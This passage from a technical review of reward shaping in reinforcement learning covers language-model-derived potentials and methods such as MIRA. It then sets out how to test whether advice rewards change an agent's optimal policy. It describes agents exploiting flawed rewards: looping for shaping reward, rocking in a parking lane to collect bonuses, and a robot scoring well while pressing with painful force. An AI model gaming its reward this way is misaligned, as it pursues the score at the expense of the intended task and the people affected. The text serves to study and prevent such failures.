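| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for six comparisons, but refinement may still have an effect. With Opus 5 in KeyCorridor, four pairs improved and six were tied. The test cannot give a p-value below 0.125 when only four pairs differ, so this result could not have been significant even without the correction. Ten pairs are too few to detect an effect if refinement only fixes an occasional bad function.

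A simpler search also did as well as refinement with warnings, using the same number of language model calls and the same amount of training. With Haiku, the researchers generated two functions, kept the better one, and produced two revisions of it using only the numerical results. This search reached 98.4% in DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% in KeyCorridor, against 94.6% and 46.5% for refinement with warnings, although these differences too could be due to chance.

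The 86.7% for KeyCorridor is probably too high. Smaller reruns with the default settings, each of three to five runs, averaged between 35% and 71%. The corresponding reruns in DoorKey-8×8 all gave at least 93%, so the gain there is much better established.

### Potentials from a language model

Other researchers use the language model's judgement as a potential, so that its mistakes cannot change the optimal policy. Hounwanou and colleagues prove this for progress scores when the subgoal is fixed, but they have not measured whether these scores speed up learning. They switched the shaping off in their only training experiment, on a 6 by 6 version of DoorKey, because scoring every step was too slow on their hardware.

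That experiment tested only the language model's plans. Agents with a plan succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for agents without one. Each group had three runs and far too little training to learn the task. The agents with a plan never advanced past the first subgoal, because the program that checked for completion did not recognise wordings such as "Turn left to face east again".

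*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* includes a fuller test. A vision language model compares pairs of images and picks the one closer to the goal. A neural network learns a score from these choices, and the method converts the score into a potential between 0 and 0.9, set to 0 at the end of an episode. The paper relies on existing theorems about fixed and changing potentials and offers no new invariance proof.

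The researchers measured discounted base reward on seven simulated robot tasks, with five runs for each method. Agents with the potential learned faster than unshaped agents, though only slightly faster on the two tasks where the image model's choices were no better than chance. When the researchers instead learned a score from such comparisons and added it directly to the reward, it helped on some tasks but interfered with learning on three.

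To test the effect of bad advice, the researchers replaced the image model with a program whose error rate they could set, and trained 20 agents to open a door at each error rate. When the program's choices were all wrong, agents at first learned more slowly than unshaped agents, but they still learned the task and later overtook the unshaped agents. The researchers suggest this was because the shaping made the agents explore more. Some of the benefit in the other experiments may therefore also have come from extra exploration rather than from the accuracy of the image model's choices.

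A method can also use potentials without keeping the guarantee. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, trained agents that were themselves language models to carry out household and science tasks described in text. A separate language model placed the agent's situation on a scale of milestones from 0 to 1, and the agent received the usual potential-based reward. But when they added up later rewards, they used a smaller discount factor, $\gamma\rho$, with ρ between 0 and 1. The potentials along the way then no longer cancel. The potential $k$ steps ahead keeps a weight of

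$$\gamma^k(1-\rho)\rho^{k-1}$$

in the agent's return, which is zero only if ρ = 1. An agent may therefore prefer a route that reaches an early milestone quickly over one that completes the task sooner. Zhao and colleagues state that this is not the policy-invariant form of shaping.

The experiments compared the method with training on final success alone, using three agent models in two text environments, with three runs for each combination. The method's success rate was higher in all six cases, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. But the method also used milestones from a successful expert attempt at each task, which the comparison lacked. It also judged each step separately, whereas the comparison gave every action in an attempt the same credit. The results show that the method as a whole helped in limited training, but they don't isolate the effect of the potentials.

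### An adjustment that fades

MIRA, the method by Nourzad and Joe-Wong that adds a fading guidance term to the advantage, leaves the reward unchanged. It stores suggestions from a language model together with the agent's own best attempts, and replaces the advantage $A_t$ with

$$\tilde A_t=\eta_t A_t+\xi_t U_t,$$

where $U_t$ is higher when the agent's action resembles a promising stored one. During training, $\eta_t$ rises to 1 and $\xi_t$ falls to 0.

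Under bounds on the size of both terms and of each policy change, MIRA's updates provably approach those of ordinary PPO. Any policy at which PPO would stop changing is then also a stopping point for MIRA. This does not guarantee an optimal policy, because PPO itself can settle on a poor one.

In their experiments, with four runs per method, MIRA learned faster than PPO early on. In FrozenLake, a small grid with holes to avoid, PPO eventually caught up. In a version of DoorKey with distracting objects, MIRA used about 30 language model queries and matched the final return of a method that used more than 500. Another method, which used a language model for reward shaping, led at first but levelled off at a lower return. Nourzad and Joe-Wong describe its shaping as potential-based. Such shaping doesn't change the optimal policy, so if the implementation was correct, the low plateau must have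 another cause.

The quality of the suggestions still mattered when training was limited. With suggestions from Gemma 3, which included checking the door after every pick-up, the agent wasted steps and performed poorly.

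## How to test whether advice has changed the final policy

An advised agent's learning curve can rise early and still level off too low. To detect this, a designer has to measure learning speed and final performance separately. If final performance is too low, the designer also has to find out whether the advice changed which policy is best or the agent failed to learn the best policy.

### Four measurements

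Four measurements describe how advice affected training, each compared with an agent that trained without it:

1. The initial advantage is the extra base reward the advised agent earns over a fixed early stretch of training.
2. The time to a threshold is the amount of training an agent needs to reach a chosen level of performance.
3. The area under the curve is performance summed over the whole run.
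4. Final performance is the base reward per episode once learning has levelled off.

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) recommend using the area under the learning curve, or the average over the curve, when the reward earned during learning matters in itself. Final performance is the only direct evidence of whether the agent ended up with a worse policy.

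All four should come from separate test episodes. The designer pauses training at regular intervals, switches off exploration and advice, and records only the base reward. Exploration alone can change the score a lot. Özkaya and Gauger (2026), in *Optimal Reward Shaping*, trained an agent to park a simulated car and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The average score levelled off at about 50 during training, but the same agent scored 95.6 with exploration off.

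For PIES, switching off the advice means setting its weight to 0. With look-ahead advice or the corrected version of DPBA, the agent must still add the potential to its estimates.

Patterson and colleagues also recommend measuring training in steps instead of episodes. In the 20 by 20 grid, an episode can last from 38 to 10,000 steps, so an agent stuck in a loop can get 263 times as much experience per episode as one that goes straight to the goal. On mountain car, Patterson and colleagues found that limiting episodes to 200 steps made a learner look better and more consistent than limiting them to 10,000. The lower limit would also make a reward cycle look less harmful, since each failed episode could waste at most 200 steps.

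### When the learning curves cross

Suppose an advised agent earns nothing for 10 episodes and then 0.8 per episode, while an unadvised agent earns nothing for 50 episodes and then 1.0 per episode.

| Measurement | Advised | Unadvised |
|---|---|---|
| Total over the first 50 episodes | 32 | 0 |
| Episodes before reaching 0.5 | 10 | 50 |
| Episodes before reaching 0.9 | Never reaches it | 50 |
| Area after 100 episodes | 72 | 50 |
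| Area after 210 episodes | 160 | 160 |
| Area after 1,000 episodes | 792 | 950 |
| Final performance | 0.8 | 1.0 |

After $n$ episodes, with $n$ at least 50, the area is $0.8(n-10)$ for the advised agent and $n-50$ for the unadvised one, and the two are equal at $n = 210$. A researcher would therefore conclude that advice helps if the experiment stopped at 100 episodes, but that it hurts if the experiment stopped at 1,000. Comparing the time to reach a threshold also depends on which threshold the designer chooses, since the advised agent reaches 0.5 much sooner but never reaches 0.9.

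### Tuning that favours speed

Researchers usually try several learning rates and advice weights and keep the best combination. If they judge by the area under the learning curve in short runs, they tend to select combinations that speed up early learning, even when the final policy is worse.

For example, suppose a large advice weight produces the advised curve above, while a small weight lets the agent earn 1.0 per episode after 40 episodes. The areas after 100 episodes are 72 and 60, respectively, so the designer picks the large weight. The small weight has the larger area only in runs of more than 160 episodes. A high learning rate can cause the same problem, because it raises the estimates quickly but can keep them fluctuating when outcomes are random.

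Tuning in two steps is safer. The designer first discards every setting whose final performance is clearly below the best, then picks the remaining setting that learns fastest. The designer should also fix the advice weight before learning whether the advice is good, and use the same weight for good and bad advice. Behboudian and colleagues instead chose a separate decay speed for each expert in their small grid.

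Trying more settings for one algorithm also biases the comparison in its favor. In that grid, they tried four learning rates for ordinary Sarsa. PIES had two learning rates and a decay constant, with four values each, which makes 64 combinations if they tried them all. Even if every setting were equally good, the best of 64 noisy averages would overestimate the true performance by about 2.3 standard errors on average, compared with about 1.0 for the best of four. Patterson and colleagues call this maximization bias and recommend trying the same number of settings for every algorithm.

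They also recommend rerunning the winning setting with new random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. In *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, each tuning run tried 200 settings on one set of seeds, and the evaluation used at least 1,000 other seeds. Using new seeds removes the bias from the winner's score, but tuning may still have missed the best setting.

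### Counting the cost of designing the reward

Designers often run trial episodes to choose the advice before the advised agent's first episode. In the crossing-curves example, the advised agent reaches 0.5 in 40 fewer episodes than the unadvised agent. If the designer used five trial runs of 100 episodes each to choose the advice, it would take 13 training runs with the same reward to save more episodes than the trials used.

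Designing a real reward can take far more training. Özkaya and Gauger allowed 500 complete training runs of 10 million steps each, or 5 billion steps, to tune 11 reward settings and 3 learning settings together. Settings sampled across the whole range scored 26.7 on average, compared with 95.6 for the best. This shows how much the settings matter, but not whether a simpler reward would have done as well with the same amount of tuning. They also don't report retraining with the best settings, so another run might score lower.

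*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods like Eureka, in which a language model repeatedly revises a reward, and counts all the training done during the search. Five rounds of ten candidate rewards, with a million training steps per candidate, take 50 million steps. For a fair comparison, the designer should give a learner without advice the same total number of steps, divided between tuning and a long final run.

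### Enough runs to see a rare failure

Advice may trap only a few agents in a suboptimal policy. Patterson and colleagues describe a learner that did very badly in about 5% of runs. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures in ten runs is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. With thirty runs it is still 21%, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 59 runs.

The designer should therefore look at individual runs as well as the average. Some researchers drop the best and worst quarters of their runs before averaging, but this could remove the agents that the advice had trapped in a suboptimal policy. Patterson and colleagues also suggest tolerance intervals, which estimate the range of performance that contains, for example, 90% of agents. A confidence interval instead shows how precisely the researcher has estimated the average.

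The designer can compare final performance by training advised and unadvised agents in pairs that face the same random events in the environment, then calculating a confidence interval for the difference within pairs. This takes fewer runs than comparing two separate averages, because an unlucky starting position affects both agents in a pair.

Advice may have lowered the reward even if the interval for its effect includes 0. If the best possible reward is 1.0 and the 95% interval runs from −0.35 to +0.25, the data are compatible with losing a third of that reward. To show that any average loss is small, the interval has to exclude any loss larger than the designer would accept.

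### Solving a small task exactly

A small enough task makes it possible to find the best policies without training an agent. Value iteration starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeatedly applies

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)+F+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

With γ = 0.99, each pass over the states reduces the largest possible error by at least 1%. In the 20 by 20 grid with an advice reward of 1, about 1,400 passes bring the error from at most 100 to below 0.0001. That is a little over 2 million updates, which a computer can do in seconds.

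The designer solves the task once with $R$ and once with $R+F$. The designer should then compare the full set of best actions in every state, because the grid has over 35 billion shortest routes and comparing a single policy from each solution is not enough. Calculating the lowest base reward among the policies that are optimal for $R+F$ also helps. As in cart-pole, advice can remove some optimal policies without doing harm, provided every policy that remains optimal does the task well.

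If the shaping reward changes during training, the designer has to solve the task using the total reward after the shaping reward has settled. For DPBA this is $R+R_{adv}$, so the exact solution would have revealed the problem that the original 100-episode experiment did not show.

The small task has to keep the features that determine whether advice is harmful. In the grid, the limit on a safe advice reward depends on γ but not on the grid's size, so a 5 by 5 grid is a good test for a 20 by 20 grid if γ stays the same. But if the designer lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.9 for the small test, an advice reward of 0.1 passes there and fails in the large grid.

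An exact solution shows which policies are best for the tested task and reward, but not whether a particular learner will find them.

### Searching for reward cycles

If a loop of $n$ moves earns a discounted total of $G$ from $R+F$, repeating it forever has a value of $G/(1-\gamma^n)$. The designer compares this with the value of finishing the task from the same state. The comparison is necessary because some loops earn positive shaping reward even under potential-based shaping, which never changes the best policy.

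If a task has too many loops to list, the designer can train an agent on the advice reward alone and watch what it does. In cart-pole, the agent should keep the pole up. In the grid, it should avoid the goal, because finishing ends the advice reward. Avoiding the goal reveals a possible loop, but the agent would do this even with an advice reward of 0.01, which is harmless once the agent also receives the base reward. The designer therefore still has to compare the loop's value with the value of finishing.

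Failing to find a loop does not prove that none exists, and advice can also change the best policy without one.

### Changing the size of the advice

The next test repeats training with the advice reward multiplied by factors such as 0.01, 0.1 and 10. A sudden drop in final performance between two factors suggests that the best policy has changed. In the grid, where the usual advice reward is 1, the best policy changes between the factors 0.01 and 0.1.

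A larger reward can also slow learning without changing the best policy, as happens when a potential is scaled too large. If the learner is only slow, more training should eventually close the gap, but if the best policy has changed, the gap will tend to persist or widen. A lasting gap does not prove that the best policy has changed, because a learner can also get stuck.

### Wrong advice and nearly right advice

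Good advice is a weak test of policy invariance. Behboudian and colleagues exposed the flaw in DPBA by using a bad expert. Bahrpeyma recommends including at least one deliberately misleading signal in every such study, and argues that without one, a researcher can't claim that a method tolerates bad advice.

Nearly right advice is worth testing separately because a designer is more likely to use it. One example is the rule "right or down" in the grid. In 361 of the 399 cells where the agent has to choose a move, both approved actions lie on a shortest route. In the other 38, along the right and bottom edges, one of them pushes the agent against a wall. Although the rule looks very accurate, the best policy with $c = 1$ never reaches the goal.

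A designer can test how the agent handles wrong advice by reversing a random 5% of the expert's recommendations and then, in a separate test, reversing only the recommendation at an important junction. The agent may be able to walk around scattered mistakes, but a single mistake at the junction could send it down the wrong corridor every time. Passing both tests supports the method only for similar mistakes, tasks and learners.

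### Removing the advice and continuing

To test whether the advice is keeping an agent at a poor policy, the designer can copy the agent when its performance levels off, then continue training one copy with the advice and the other without it. Both copies keep exploring and use the same learning rate.

| Base performance with advice | Base performance without advice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
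| Improves | Improves | The agent had not finished learning |
| Stays low | Improves | The advice was keeping it at a poor policy |
| Stays low | Stays low | The agent is stuck, or has not had time to unlearn the advice |

An agent can take a long time to unlearn the effects of advice. Suppose an agent in the grid has learned to value pushing against the wall next to the goal at 100 and entering the goal at 2. Without advice, a push earns nothing, but each update still includes the high estimate for the next push. With a learning rate of 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the estimate falls by only 0.05% per push, so the agent would have to push about 7,800 times before it fell below 2. In a short test, removing the advice would wrongly appear to make no difference.

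### Training past the plateau

Patterson and colleagues distinguish runs that measure early learning, runs that show whether an agent reaches a near-optimal policy, and much longer runs that show whether it keeps that policy. Testing advice requires the longest kind, because the agent may start following a reward cycle only after many updates. If the learning curve flattens after 50 episodes, the designer could continue to 500 and measure final performance over the last 100.

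A flat curve can also mean that the learning rate has become too small for the policy to change. Repeating the run with a constant learning rate helps rule this out.

Designers should also report the last policy as well as the best one saved during the run. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices and found that only four clearly helped, including keeping the saved policy that scored highest on the generated reward. This is a reasonable way to obtain a good policy, but it can hide a later decline, and it can select the wrong policy if the reward is flawed. In the grid with $c = 1$, for example, it would select the agent that pushes against the wall.

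### Large tasks with no known optimum

In a large task, the designer can compare the advised agent with an unadvised agent that has trained for much longer. If the unadvised agent reliably earns more base reward, the advised agent's policy is suboptimal. If it earns less, the advised policy may still be suboptimal, because the unadvised agent may never have learned the task.

The designer therefore also needs the best policy known from any source, such as a hand-written controller or an agent trained with a different reward. Scoring both policies on $R$ and on $R+F$ helps to locate the problem. Suppose the advised policy earns less base reward than the best known policy:

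- If it earns more of $R+F$, the combined reward ranks the worse policy above the better one. The designer has to change the advice reward.
- If it also earns less of $R+F$, the learner has missed a policy that is better by both measures. The designer should first look for a problem with the learner or the length of training.

In the grid with $c = 1$, looping earns more of the combined reward than the direct route, so the problem is the advice reward. This test compares the agent with a better policy, so it avoids the false alarms that come from flagging every agent with a high shaped return and a low success rate. But both results depend on how good the best known policy is. Even the second result does not rule out a changed optimum, since an undiscovered policy might earn still more of $R+F$ while doing the task badly.

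The designer should also look at what the agent does. Özkaya and Gauger found that some agents rocked back and forth in the parking lane without straightening up. These agents collected a bonus for staying in the lane while avoiding penalties for poor alignment. Other agents stayed on the road because they had learned that the collision penalty was too large to risk.

People watching video of an agent can miss important details. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two authors rated recordings of trained agents. Their ratings of task completion correlated well with the benchmark score in robot-arm tasks (0.78), but only weakly for assistive robots (0.36) and simulated humanoids (0.26). One assistive robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but pressed on the arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A designer who watches video should therefore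 also record forces, speeds and anything else that determines whether the behaviour is acceptable.

The same study found problems with the benchmark rewards themselves. Of 67 learned policies for humanoid walking and crawling, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Simple scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned similar rewards. A test that uses only the base reward can't detect this problem.

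### Checking a reward against people's preferences

Designers can also check whether a reward ranks behaviour as a person would. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a measure for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, which are records of an agent's states and actions, and the designer calculates which trajectory in each pair earns more discounted reward. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

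$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the full formula also adjusts for ties.

Suppose a person compares the direct route in the grid with each of two endless loops and prefers the direct route both times. The table gives the total reward for each trajectory.

| Advice reward | Direct route | Right and left forever | Pushing against the wall | Coefficient |
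|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.4 | 50.3 | 100 | −1 |
| 0.02 | 1.32 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.007 | 0.503 | 1.000 | 1 |

If the person had never seen the agent push against the wall, an advice reward of 0.02 would have received a perfect score of 1, so the check is reliable only if it includes a wide enough range of behaviour. It also relies on people's stated preferences, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* warns that the result may be misleading if these don't reflect what people really think.

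For potential-based shaping, the trajectories in a pair should start in the same state and run to the end, so that the shaping reward changes both totals by the same amount. If the designer uses clips that stop early, the potential of the last state remains in each total and can reverse the ranking.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people design rewards. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them saw the total reward for each trajectory, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time otherwise. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were so small that its true size is very uncertain. Setting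 the weights was hard work in both groups, taking an average of 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without it.

For each reward, Muslimani and colleagues trained five agents, saved five policies from each near the end of training, and tested each policy in five episodes without exploration. The resulting 125 episodes per reward come from only five independent training runs, so the design could easily miss a rare failure.

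### Rewards that fit only one learner

A reward tuned by trial and error can work with one learner and fail with another. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published work on self-driving cars. All eight groups of authors who described their design process had tuned the reward this way until their agent behaved acceptably. Only one of ten papers fully described the reward, discount factor, conditions for ending an episode and length of a time step. Without these details, other researchers can't calculate whether an advice reward is small enough to be safe.

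In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed in computational experiments that designers can overfit a reward to a learning algorithm and its settings. They also found overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards. The experts typically set rewards by judging how good each action was in each state. A learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards, so rewards that look sensible for single actions can together specify the wrong task, and plain advice has the same weakness.

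An advice reward can be overfitted to the discount factor. In the grid, a reward of 0.01 is safe with γ = 0.99 but not with γ = 0.999. Before sharing or reusing a reward, a designer should therefore test it with another learning algorithm and other reasonable settings, including a higher discount factor. It also helps to test it from starting positions that weren't used in the design.

### What a proof settles and what a test settles

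A correct proof of policy invariance covers every task and every piece of advice that meets its conditions, including mistaken advice that nobody thought to test. It does not show that the agent will learn quickly, that the base reward describes the right task, or that the program implements the method correctly. A test runs the actual program and learner, but only on the cases the designer tried, so no number of successful runs can prove a general claim of invariance. One exact counterexample disproves such a claim. A failed training run is weaker evidence against it because the learner may have got stuck.

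For potential-based methods, the designer can check the program directly by confirming that, over any part of an episode that starts in state $s$ and ends $k$ steps later in state $s'$, the discounted shaping rewards add up to $\gamma^k\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, with $\Phi(s')=0$ if the episode ends there. The designer should run this check from many points during training, because a check that started only at the beginning of DPBA's training would have given a total of 0 and missed the problem.

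### A checklist

1. Write down the base reward, advice reward, discount factor and conditions for ending an episode.
2. Solve a small version exactly with and without the shaping reward, and compare the best policies.
3. Look for loops that earn more than finishing the task.
4. Give the advised and unadvised learners equal budgets, including the cost of designing the advice.
5. Choose settings by final performance first and speed second, then run them again with new seeds.
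6. Repeat training with larger and smaller advice rewards, and with good, nearly right and wrong advice.
7. Train well past the plateau, with one copy of the agent continuing without advice.
8. Compare final base reward with a long unadvised run and the best known policy, and report intervals and individual failures.
9. Watch the agent's behaviour, and test the reward with a different learner before reusing it.
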